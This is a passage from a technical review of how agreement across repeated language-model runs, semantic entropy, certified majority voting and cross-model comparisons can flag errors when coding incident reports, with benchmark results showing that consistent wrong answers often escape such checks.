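Repeated runs can also all omit a factor that the report supports. Suppose the model extracts such a factor in only 2% of runs. The probability that five runs all miss it is $0.98^5$, or about 90%, and the analyst then has no label or quotation to score. Twenty runs still all miss it 67% of the time, and it takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of extracting it at least once.

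The same arithmetic shows how little an analyst can conclude from never having seen an answer. An answer with probability $u$ stays unseen after $t$ runs with probability $(1-u)^t$. For tasks where each run gives a single answer, *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses this to derive an upper limit on probability that holds for all unseen answers at once. If the procedure as a whole may fail 5% of the time, an unseen answer could still have a probability as high as 0.60 after five runs, 0.24 after 20 and 0.12 after 50.

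Sampling until the rare factors turn up is possible, but it also produces false labels that an expert has to review. Suppose the taxonomy contains 15 other factors that the report doesn't support, and the model assigns each of them in 2% of runs. 149 runs will probably find the real factor, but they will also produce about 14 of the 15 false ones. The expert would then have to review most of the taxonomy, and could just as well check the report against the whole list without the model.

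A remedy that takes less work is to have the model answer "present" or "absent" for every factor on the list. Each omission then becomes an explicit "absent" code with its own self-consistency, which leaves no gaps in the table. Asking about a factor directly may also make the model more likely to find it. But if the model still wrongly answers "absent" in 98% of runs, the omission has become a consistent error, and the 80% rule does not flag it for review.

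### Where disagreement comes from

A label that appears in three of five runs can have several explanations, and not all of them call for an expert:

| Source of the disagreement | Invented example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | "We lost the link" could mean the control link or the video link | The reporter or another record |
| Overlapping categories | A late decision to land fits both "decision-making" and "situational awareness" | A rule in the coding manual |
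| Missing knowledge | The model misinterprets a manufacturer's error code | An expert who knows the code |
| Sampling noise | The model assigns the label in 90% of runs, but two of these five happened to leave it out | More runs |

Expert review works best when the model lacks knowledge, since the expert can simply correct the label, and it isn't needed for sampling noise. When categories overlap, as with the low battery in the drone report, the expert's choice also has to go into the coding manual. When the text is ambiguous, an expert who has only the text can't resolve it any better than the model can. The right code may then be "undetermined", because forcing a choice would hide the uncertainty without removing it.

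The agreement score is the same in all four cases, but quotations can help tell them apart, as they did for the invented drone report.

Low precision among flags therefore does not always mean that the signal is faulty. An expert may correctly find that a flagged report is ambiguous and still confirm the majority label, in which case a table of right and wrong codes counts the review as a false alarm.

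### Semantic entropy

Counting identical labels doesn't work for free-text extractions, such as a short description of what failed. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure for this case. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. They then computed the entropy of the groups:

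$$H = -\sum_{g} P(g)\,\ln P(g)$$

$P(g)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $g$. When the provider doesn't supply token probabilities, the share of answers in each group works about as well. If all ten answers mean the same thing, $H$ is 0. A split of nine to one gives 0.33, and five to five gives 0.69.

For a code that is either present or absent, semantic entropy adds nothing to self-consistency, because it rises as the majority shrinks and so ranks the cases in the same order. With more than two possible codes, the rankings can differ. A split of 6 and 4 has an entropy of 0.67, while a split of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has an entropy of 1.23, although the leading code has 60% of the runs in both.

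Grouping answers also introduces errors. A Llama 2 model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in separate groups and scored the model as uncertain. The difference matters for some purposes, such as matching reports to a maintenance log, but not for others, such as counting incidents by year.

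Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and maths questions, with models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for an entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. They left out the passages that contained the answers because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. This limits how far the result applies to coding reports, where the report is always in the prompt. Coding errors are more likely to come from misreading the report or misunderstanding the category than from a fact the model never learned.

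Farquhar and colleagues target confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes names the right mutation of the KRAS protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. They exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because of a misconception in its training data or a systematic failure of reasoning, and say that these need separate treatment. They also don't try to separate uncertainty in the data from uncertainty due to limited information, so you can't tell from a high score which row of the table above applies.

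Their tests counted every wrong answer, including the consistent ones, so they describe the results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. That is fair, but an analyst wants to catch all wrong extractions, and 0.79 is not a lower bound on how well the method does that.

In another experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 regenerate sentences of a biography. The new sentences often covered a different part of the person's life, which looked like disagreement about the facts. The researchers solved this by turning each claim into questions and sampling the answers. Similarly, a model that lists the factors in an incident report may leave one out because it listed others, without any conflict over whether that factor was present. Asking about each factor separately removes this source of false alarms.

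### What a certificate certifies

The answer with the highest probability in a distribution is its *mode*. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, calculate how many runs it takes before the majority answer is very likely to be the mode. Let $k$ be the number of possible answers and $\delta$ the gap between the probabilities of the leading answer and the runner-up. The chance that the majority of $n$ independent runs is not the mode is then at most

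$$(k-1)\,e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

To keep this chance below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to make

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2}\,\ln\frac{k-1}{\varepsilon}$$

For a code that is either present or absent, with $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the formula gives 150 runs if the model splits 60 to 40 and seven if it splits 98 to 2. The bound is loose for small samples (a direct calculation for the 60 to 40 split gives about 65 runs), but it correctly shows that more lopsided splits need fewer runs. A wrong label that the model gives in 98% of runs is therefore among the easiest to certify.

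The paper says at one point that the formula guarantees the majority vote is "correct". The theorem supports this only if "correct" means equal to the mode.

Since nobody knows $\delta$ in advance, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also give a rule for deciding when to stop during sampling. It uses a score to measure the evidence that the current leader is really ahead of the runner-up. The score starts at 1. Each run that gives the leading answer multiplies it by $2\theta$, and each run that gives the runner-up multiplies it by $2(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a number between 0.5 and 1. If the leader isn't really ahead, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\varepsilon$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The analyst can therefore check it after every run. With $\theta = 0.9$, six votes in a row for the leader raise the score to $1.8^6$, or about 34, which is past the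 20 required for $\varepsilon$ = 5%. A second score compares the leader with all the remaining answers together, and the analyst can stop once both scores reach $1/\varepsilon$.

The paper's results show the difference between finding the mode and finding the correct answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the majority answer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right on 61.6% of problems with ten runs and 62.2% with a hundred. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 36.0% and 36.6%. The ninety extra runs per problem gave a much better estimate of the mode but left nearly all the errors in place.

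Among the same problems, harder ones tended to have a smaller gap between the leading answer and the runner-up. This is a reason to expect some signal in the vote share, but it is an observation about these models on maths problems and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Some developers train a model further by rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority answer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that this widens the gap between that answer and the alternatives. Accuracy also rose in their experiments, but when the majority answer is wrong, the training makes the model repeat it more consistently, so the error is harder to flag.

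Ota and colleagues extend certification to tasks where the set of possible answers isn't known beforehand. They state that certifying the mode is "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness". Their motivating example is emergency-room triage, where a model's score would affect how soon a patient sees a doctor. A certificate there would keep the hospital from acting on a score that only came up by chance, but not from acting on one that the model gives every time and that underrates the patient's condition.

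### How wrong answers come to agree

Repeated runs of a model can agree strongly on a wrong answer for two reasons. The model may favour one wrong answer to a given question, so that independent runs repeatedly give it, or the runs may depend on each other. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to measure how much of the agreement the first reason explains.

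They worked with batches of runs on the same question and kept the batches in which the most common answer was wrong. Their index is the average share of runs that gave this wrong answer, divided by a reference value:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\text{average agreement in wrong batches}}{(1-p)/(C-1)}$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy of a single run and $C$ is the number of possible answers, so the reference is the share each wrong answer would get if errors were spread evenly. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 had a $p$ of 0.474 and a $\Gamma$ of 4.94. These values imply an average agreement of 87% in batches whose majority was wrong.

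The researchers then simulated what independent runs would produce. In the first simulation, wrong votes fell evenly on the wrong options, and agreement in the wrong batches was about 38%. For the second, the *preference null*, they used the question's other batches to estimate how often the model gets it right and which wrong answers it favours. They drew independent votes with those probabilities and again kept the batches with a wrong majority. Agreement rose to about 79%. The *coverage*, $\phi$, is the index from this second simulation divided by the observed index. It was 0.92, where 1 would mean that a fixed preference for certain wrong answers on each question is enough to explain all the agreement.

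| Models | Benchmark | Coverage $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, mini and nano | GPQA-Diamond | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1, mini and nano | AIME (competition maths) | 0.59 to 0.78 |
| Five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models | GPQA-Diamond | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| The same five models | AIME | 1.01 to 1.06 |

The researchers confirmed by simulation that values slightly above 1 come from estimating the preferences on few batches. A fixed preference therefore explains all of the wrong agreement in all ten combinations of open-weight model and benchmark. Zhang and colleagues call such agreement "mechanical". This should not reassure reviewers, because it is the case worked out above, in which a model gives the wrong label with probability 0.98 and nearly every additional run repeats it.

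The data can't show whether the lower values for GPT-4.1 come from the model family or the protocol, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The open-weight runs all used the same prompt and a temperature of 0.7. The GPT-4.1 runs all came from the public data of Ding's audit, for which 53 students each wrote their own prompts and nobody recorded the temperature.

Differences between the students' prompts could produce this result on their own. Suppose half of the prompts lead the model to wrong answer A in 95% of runs, and the other half lead it to wrong answer B just as often. Every batch shows 95% agreement. But the preference estimated across many students is an even split between A and B, so a simulated batch of 50 votes agrees on only about 56%. Coverage would be about 0.59 even though every run was independent.

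Two details in the paper fit this explanation. When the researchers let the preference vary from batch to batch, the simulation produced more agreement than they observed on AIME. On both benchmarks, coverage is lowest for GPT-4.1 mini with a plain prompt, which has almost seven batches per question, while the other GPT-4.1 sets have about two and a half. Averaging over more students' prompts would flatten the estimated preference further. Running GPT-4.1 under the fixed protocol would show whether this explanation is correct.

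Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the full spread of votes identifies wrong majority answers better than the leading answer's share does. Both had an AUROC of 0.77 across the GPT-4.1 data, so an analyst loses little by using the leading answer's share, which is simpler.

### Changing the prompt or the model

Resampling keeps the prompt, the context and the model fixed, so it can't expose an error that one of them causes. Ding's data give some indication of how much this can matter. Zhang and colleagues paired batches of GPT-4.1 mini's answers to the same GPQA question under two different sampling conditions. In 70 pairs, at least 98% of the runs in one batch agreed, but in 17% of these pairs the other batch had a different majority answer. Fresh runs from the same distribution would almost never produce a different majority, so something other than chance must have changed between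 the batches, most likely the prompt. Each question has one right answer, so when the majorities differed, at least one was wrong, and resampling would have missed the error whenever the near-unanimous answer was wrong.

For incident coding, useful changes to the prompt include reordering the categories, replacing the worked examples, or removing metadata such as the outcome of the flight. If a label disappears when the categories are reordered, it depended on their order and not on the report. Agreement across changed prompts is not self-consistency in the strict sense, so analysts should report it separately. A simple version is to run the extraction with two different prompts.

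A different model can expose errors that persist however the prompt is changed, provided it doesn't make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard with more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

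Two models could exceed the 33% agreement expected from random choice without having anything in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and an error in the answer key counts as a mistake that all good models share. The cause makes no difference for flagging, though, because a shared wrong answer raises no flag.

Suppose a second model is also wrong on half of the items that the first model labels incorrectly. If their wrong labels match a third of the time, disagreement exposes 83% of the first model's errors. If they match 60% of the time, it exposes 70%. On a code that is either present or absent, two wrong labels always match, so disagreement exposes only the 50% of errors where the second model is right.

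Models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for the company and, where they knew it, the architecture. Replacing a weak second model with a strong one therefore reduces the number of mistakes the second model makes, but increases the share that coincide with the first model's. Models from different companies are not necessarily independent either. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

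The same correlation makes a second model less reliable as a judge. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that this overrated models less accurate than the judge, because shared mistakes were marked as correct. They also cite earlier work in which changing the prompt or temperature did little to diversify a single model's output. That work concerned generated text such as computer code, so it may not carry over to labels, but it is a reason not to assume that a reworded prompt gives an independent answer.

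Some errors will remain after all of these changes because their cause lies outside the model. If the manual's definition of "communication failure" excludes frozen video, but no prompt includes that definition, every model may apply that label to frozen video, whatever the prompt. Adding the definition could correct the label, but the analyst could not tell from agreement or disagreement between runs that it was missing.

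## Controlled tests of agreement on questions with known answers

Consistent errors are possible in theory, but how common they are has to be measured. Researchers do this by running a model repeatedly on questions that have an answer key and checking how often it repeats the same wrong answer. Most of the questions come from exams, quizzes and maths contests, so the results apply to incident reports only indirectly.

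### How well agreement ranks answers

Low agreement does point to errors. Across six benchmarks, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, sampled 30 answers per question from each of 16 models. They then computed the AUROC of plain self-consistency and of two variants. One paraphrases the question, and the other puts a sentence in front of it that is on the same general topic but has no bearing on the answer:

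| Benchmark | Task | Same prompt | Paraphrases | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| FActScore | Facts in long texts | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | Computer code | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple choice | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | Multiple choice | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

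Plain self-consistency beats chance on all six benchmarks, and by a wide margin on four. The two weak results are both on multiple-choice questions. With only four or five options, wrong answers coincide more often, which is a concern for incident coding, where the model also picks from a fixed list. But the benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, so the format may not fully explain the weak results.

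Ding's audit, published in July 2026, shows a similar difference. In it, 53 students each ran one of three comparisons: GPT-4.1 nano against mini, mini against the full GPT-4.1, or mini with and without written-out reasoning. The assignment specified 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Together they collected 265,000 samples on 394 questions. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, and AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

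Ding used Spearman's rank correlation (0 for no relation, 1 for a perfect match) to measure how closely agreement on a question tracked whether the majority answer was correct. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. All twelve correlations were positive, and they stayed positive after Ding accounted for several students answering the same question. Agreement therefore does predict correctness, but only weakly, and more weakly when there are few answer options.

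Ding also compared self-consistency with two other scores on 50 GPQA questions. Self-consistency had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it gave to "true" when asked about its own answer. The differences could be due to chance with so few questions, but the comparison gives no reason to replace repeated runs with either alternative.

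### What a threshold of 0.8 lets through

An analyst can't work out from a correlation how many errors would escape review. The best data on that come from *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (October 2026), by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova of the investment firm Vanguard. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions, 200 from each of four sets. Three sets contain multiple-choice questions from professional exams. For the fourth, FinQA, the model has to find figures in financial tables or calculate them from the tables.

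For each question, the researchers collected the model's answer to the original and to three altered versions. They scored the agreement of the four answers as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln 4}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answers, so four identical answers score 1 and four different ones score 0. Their counts can be arranged as a flagging rule that sends every case below 0.8 to an expert:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
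|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (below 0.8) | 801 | 1,577 | 2,378 |
| Passed (0.8 or above) | 1,213 | 19,579 | 20,792 |
| Total | 2,014 | 21,156 | 23,170 |

The rule flags 10.3% of the cases, and 33.7% of those flagged are wrong. It catches 801 of the 2,014 errors, or 39.8%. The error rate among the cases that pass is 5.8%, compared with 8.7% for all cases.

This is a useful result for a signal that needs no answer key. The odds of an error are about 0.51 in the flagged group and 0.06 in the passed group, a ratio of 8.2. Reviewing the flagged 10.3% of cases finds almost four times as many errors as an expert would expect to find in a random 10.3%, but three in five errors still enter the analysis unreviewed.

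Nine of the ten kinds of alteration change the question or its options, for example by reordering the options, translating the question or adding irrelevant text, so this is not self-consistency in the strict sense. The tenth, which the researchers call self-consistency, repeats the question with different instructions for reasoning. Plain resampling keeps the prompt the same, so a model's wrong answers would probably be unanimous even more often.

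Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem doesn't depend on the threshold, because the share of consistent errors hardly changes above 0.6. This claim is weaker than it looks because, with four multiple-choice answers, a three-to-one split scores 0.59 and the only higher score is 1. Every threshold from 0.6 to 1 therefore flags the same multiple-choice cases.

They also report that 77.7% of the consistent errors were identical in all versions, and describe this as the central evidence for a stable failure. Those 942 cases equal the total number of consistent errors in the three multiple-choice sets (248, 317 and 377). Multiple-choice answers had to be identical to be scored as consistent, so the 77.7% appears to be the share of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice questions, and to give no further information about how the models behave.

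The sample is also smaller than the total of 2,014 errors makes it look. The test used six combinations of models, each pairing a tested model with the models that wrote and checked the alterations. A question can be counted once for each kind of alteration in each combination, so a single question that a model always gets wrong can account for dozens of errors.

The capture rate differs a lot between the four sets:

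| Question set | Errors | Flagged | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 267 | 52% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 225 | 42% |
| CMT | 630 | 253 | 40% |
| FinQA | 327 | 56 | 17% |

FinQA is the only set in which the model must answer from a supplied document, and it has by far the lowest capture rate. The marking may partly explain this, since a model that consistently rounds differently from the answer key would give the same wrong answer on every run. Even so, the result does not support the idea that agreement works better when the model is given the evidence.

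Ding's figures allow the same calculation for GPQA, where an entry is one student's 50 samples on one question. The full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of entries, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The following table treats entries below 80% agreement as flagged. The capture rates are approximate because they come from rounded percentages. The table gives ranges for GPT-4.1 mini because three groups of students tested it with a plain prompt.

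| Model | Wrong overall | Flagged | Capture rate | Wrong in passed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48–49% | 33–41% | 41–54% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, written-out reasoning | 42% | 41% | 61% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 23% | 29% | 48% |

About 65% of the flagged GPT-4.1 entries are wrong, so most flags would be justified. But reviewing the flagged entries, almost a quarter of the total, would leave an error rate of 48% in the rest, only slightly below the 52% across all entries.

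Written-out reasoning gave the best results in the table. It raised single-sample accuracy by about seven percentage points. However, Ding found only borderline evidence that it improved the correlation between agreement and correctness on GPQA, and no evidence that it did on AIME. Most of the improvement in the passed set may therefore come from the model making fewer mistakes, with little change in how well agreement detects them.

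### Larger models and more consistent mistakes

The full GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini on the same GPQA questions, with average agreement of 0.89 against 0.82, but slightly less accurate (48% against 52%). Nobody had logged the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples on 48 questions. The full model was again more consistent, with the same average agreement figures, but no more accurate, as both models answered 48% of the questions correctly.

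Ding found similar results in a small check on Anthropic's Claude models, sampling ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. The largest model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. About 15 of its 20 wrong answers therefore passed the agreement threshold. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right more often (63% against 58%, a difference of only two or three questions), and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Ding could not control the temperature and calls the check exploratory.

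In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of model size more directly by counting *self-consistent errors* in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. They define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer at temperature zero that has the same meaning as all 15 further answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so.

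If this holds for incident coding, a larger share of a better model's errors will be consistent across runs, and agreement checks will miss them. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 consistent errors per 100 answers, and a larger one makes 5 and 10. A flag that caught every inconsistent error would capture 75% of the small model's errors and 33% of the larger one's. The larger model is still the better choice, since no more of its errors go unflagged and experts have fewer to correct. But a capture rate measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for its replacement.

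Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes more errors count as self-consistent than sampling at 1.0, the temperature specified for Ding's students. Fifteen matching answers are also compatible with the model giving that answer only 82% of the time in the long run, so some of these errors would show up as disagreement if the researchers drew more samples.

Consistency in a broader sense doesn't show which model is safer either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured whether a model applies a concept the same way when writing something and when later judging it. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, then answers the rewritten question. The test involves no repeated sampling, so a model could score well and still give varying answers to one prompt, or the reverse.

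They compared these scores with a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Among ten models, the more consistent ones reproduced more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions. In their regression, a consistency score 0.3 higher was associated with about 40% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

The link between consistency and mistakes holds only between models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently were no more or less prone to mistakes, so the link doesn't help a reviewer decide which of that model's extractions to check. The comparison between models is also fragile, because it rests on only ten models and weakens substantially when one of the twelve tests is left out. That test measures whether a model will endorse an answer with an incomplete explanation. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would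 look consistent on such a test and might also let medical mistakes through. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency.

### Agreement that depends on the layout

Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions reflects an option's position more than its content. Ding tested this with 48 GPQA questions, 12 with each letter as the correct answer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two shuffled orders. If a model knows the answer, it should choose the same option text in every order.

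GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order of the options for only 35% of the questions, while GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Both models also chose the letter D only about 15% of the time, whichever option was there, compared with the 25% expected if they chose all four letters equally often.

Accuracy also fell, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. Chance may explain part of the drop, since the confidence intervals overlap. A bias against answering D doesn't explain it, because the correct answers were already spread evenly over the four letters before the shuffling.

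These results strengthen the case for reordering the categories between runs when coding incidents. The benefit may be limited, because 136 of the consistent errors on the financial questions persisted through three reorderings of the options.

Rewording the question doesn't reliably help either. Wu and colleagues found that paraphrasing had a slightly lower AUROC than plain repetition on every benchmark. They suggest that a model asked to paraphrase a question sometimes changes its meaning, which produces disagreement on questions that the tested model can answer. Their preferred method adds a sentence before the unchanged question. For example, it adds a sentence about many tourists visiting an ancient castle at the weekend before a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace. The score is the similarity between the answers given with and without the added sentences.

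This method did better than plain repetition on all six benchmarks, by 0.02 to 0.08. However, it used 60 answers per question, compared with 30 for plain repetition, and the researchers were testing their own method. In incident coding, the added sentence would also have to stay clearly separate from the narrative, because almost any remark there about the weather or the crew could count as evidence for a factor.

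### Errors shared across model families

A second model exposes a consistent error only if it gives a different answer. On the GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got wrong, Ding counted how often they chose the same wrong option, and estimated how often this would happen by chance given each model's preferred letters:

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
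|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Both companies' models were usually confident on these questions, with average agreement of about 0.8 or more. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, and on one of these they all chose D where the answer key has B. That agreement may mean that the key is wrong, and Ding accepts that some GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabelled. Some of the answers counted as errors in this section are therefore probably correct.

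GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also tended to fail on the same financial questions. Both were wrong on 282 of the 4,264 cases that both answered, while independent errors would have produced about 45 shared errors. Zhang and colleagues report 3.5 times the expected number, but they compare only the 159 shared *consistent* errors with the number expected for all shared errors. Using all 282 shared errors gives about six times. Some excess is inevitable because some questions are hard for every model.

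Their conclusion that combining models does not detect these errors goes too far. If the two models had similar error rates, an expectation of 45 implies that each was wrong on about 440 cases, and that about a third of each model's errors fell on cases the other got right. Comparing the two answers would expose all of those errors, as well as any shared failures where the two wrong answers differed.

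Radiology questions gave comparable results. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had groups of three models vote on 200 multiple-choice questions. Given reference text from a radiology website, a group of large models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek reached the right majority answer on 87% of the questions. The group got 26 questions wrong, and on 18 of them (9% of all questions) all three models chose the same wrong option, so disagreement among the models would have flagged at most eight of the errors. In other groups, a smaller share of the errors was unanimous. For three mid-sized models from different companies, given the same reference text, it was 11 of 28.

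Tan and colleagues report much less overlap. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made a self-consistent error. The test questions had no fixed options, so the models could give many different wrong answers. The Llama model is also much larger, and its error counted only if it appeared in every sample. For an analyst whose codes are either present or absent, overlap is likely to be closer to the multiple-choice results, or even higher.

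### Detectors that look beyond agreement

Tan and colleagues also tested whether other signals can find self-consistent errors. They built two test sets for each model, each with the same number of errors and correct answers. In one set all the errors were self-consistent, and in the other all were inconsistent. The ranges below cover four models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and two sources of questions:

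| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's judgment of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The failure of semantic entropy is almost entirely due to how the researchers chose the errors. They included an error only if all its samples agreed, so its entropy is close to zero. They included correct answers whether or not the samples agreed, so some correct answers have higher entropy than the errors. This alone lowers semantic entropy's score to chance or below. The results for the other detectors are more informative because choosing errors this way doesn't force a model to give them a high token probability or judge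 them correct.

A *probe* is a small neural network trained on labelled examples to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, using the numbers inside the model as it processes each answer. It did best of the single-model methods, though its AUROC on self-consistent errors dropped to between 0.69 and 0.79 when it was trained on one source of questions and tested on the other. A probe trained on one hospital's reports might also lose accuracy on another's.

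As a remedy, the researchers showed the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's internal states, and combined the two scores. This needs only one pass through the second model, while comparing the answers of two models takes repeated runs of both. For answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a large Llama model as the second model raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.83 to 0.88. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped a little.

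Analysts usually can't access the internal states of commercial models such as GPT-5.5, but they can choose a second model that they run themselves. In the Llama example, the second model's probe alone reached 0.87 without access to the first model's internal states. Unlike the agreement signals, the method needs a set of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

### Voting and early stopping

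Repeated runs can also replace a single answer with the majority answer, but a test by Wind and colleagues suggests that this does little to reduce the need for flagging. They tried voting with eight models on their radiology questions. Averaged over all models and conditions, it changed accuracy and each of the safety measures by less than half a percentage point. A radiologist had labelled wrong options as high-risk if acting on them could plausibly cause serious harm. Without any supplied text, voting over up to 20 answers reduced the share of high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%.

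Voting could change few answers because the models rarely disagreed with themselves. It changes an answer only where the single run differs from the majority, and average confidence, which the researchers computed from the spread of the sampled answers, was at least 94.6% in every condition. These results concern the answers that voting selects and don't test whether an expert could have used the remaining disagreement.

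Ding found agreement more useful for deciding how many samples to draw. In a simulation on the stored samples, a rule that stopped sampling once the answers reached a consensus used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate for the majority answer. For GPT-4.1 mini with written-out reasoning, it used 82% fewer samples. An analyst can use this rule to save money when choosing an answer, but not when flagging answers for review.

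Sending the low-agreement questions to a larger model did not improve accuracy. Ding simulated a chain that passed uncertain questions from the smaller models up to the full GPT-4.1. The chain's accuracy peaked at 36%, while GPT-4.1 mini alone reached 40%. The larger model was no better on these questions. Likewise, flagging cases for human review improves the data only if the expert codes them more accurately than the model did.

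### Exam questions and incident reports

Most of these questions test a model's knowledge rather than the reading ability that incident coding tests. The radiology study comes somewhat closer to incident coding because its 34 models also answered the questions after being given a clinician's short explanation supporting the correct option. With the explanation, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%.

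The errors that remained with the text were about as consistent as those without it. Wind and colleagues counted a high-risk error as dangerously overconfident if the model's repeated answers gave a confidence of at least 0.8. This applied to 8.0 of the 12.0 percentage points of high-risk errors without the text, and to 1.6 of the 2.6 with it. Reviewing only answers with confidence below 0.8 would therefore have missed about two thirds of the high-risk errors without the text and three fifths with it. The clinicians wrote the explanations knowing the correct answer, which makes them more helpful than an incident report. Reports are easier to misread, and it is unclear whether that leads to more variation between runs or more repeated mistakes.

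Error rates also differ. GPT-4.1 missed half of the GPQA questions, which experts wrote to be difficult, whereas a label such as "communication failure" is often obvious from the narrative. The precision of the flags would probably be lower for such labels because there are fewer errors to find, and the capture rate might be higher or lower.

Each exam question requires a single answer, so these tests don't include the kind of omission that matters most in a safety analysis, such as leaving out the second of two contributing factors. None of the researchers asked for supporting quotations and compared them between runs, so the results don't measure evidence stability.

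Each question also appears only once in an exam, whereas a coding project applies the same question to thousands of reports. A misunderstanding that loses the model one mark in an exam could distort the total for a factor. Consistent errors could therefore affect a ranking of causes much more than their share of exam answers suggests.

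## Studies of extraction from real reports and documents

Researchers have studied extraction from real documents with four designs, which differ in what they record:

| What the researchers record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Whether each extraction is right | The error rate, overall and by field |
| Whether repeated runs match | How many extractions a flagging rule would send to an expert |
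| Both, reported as separate averages | Whether the less repeatable fields or models are also less accurate |
| Both, compared for each extraction | The capture rate and the error rate of the passed set |

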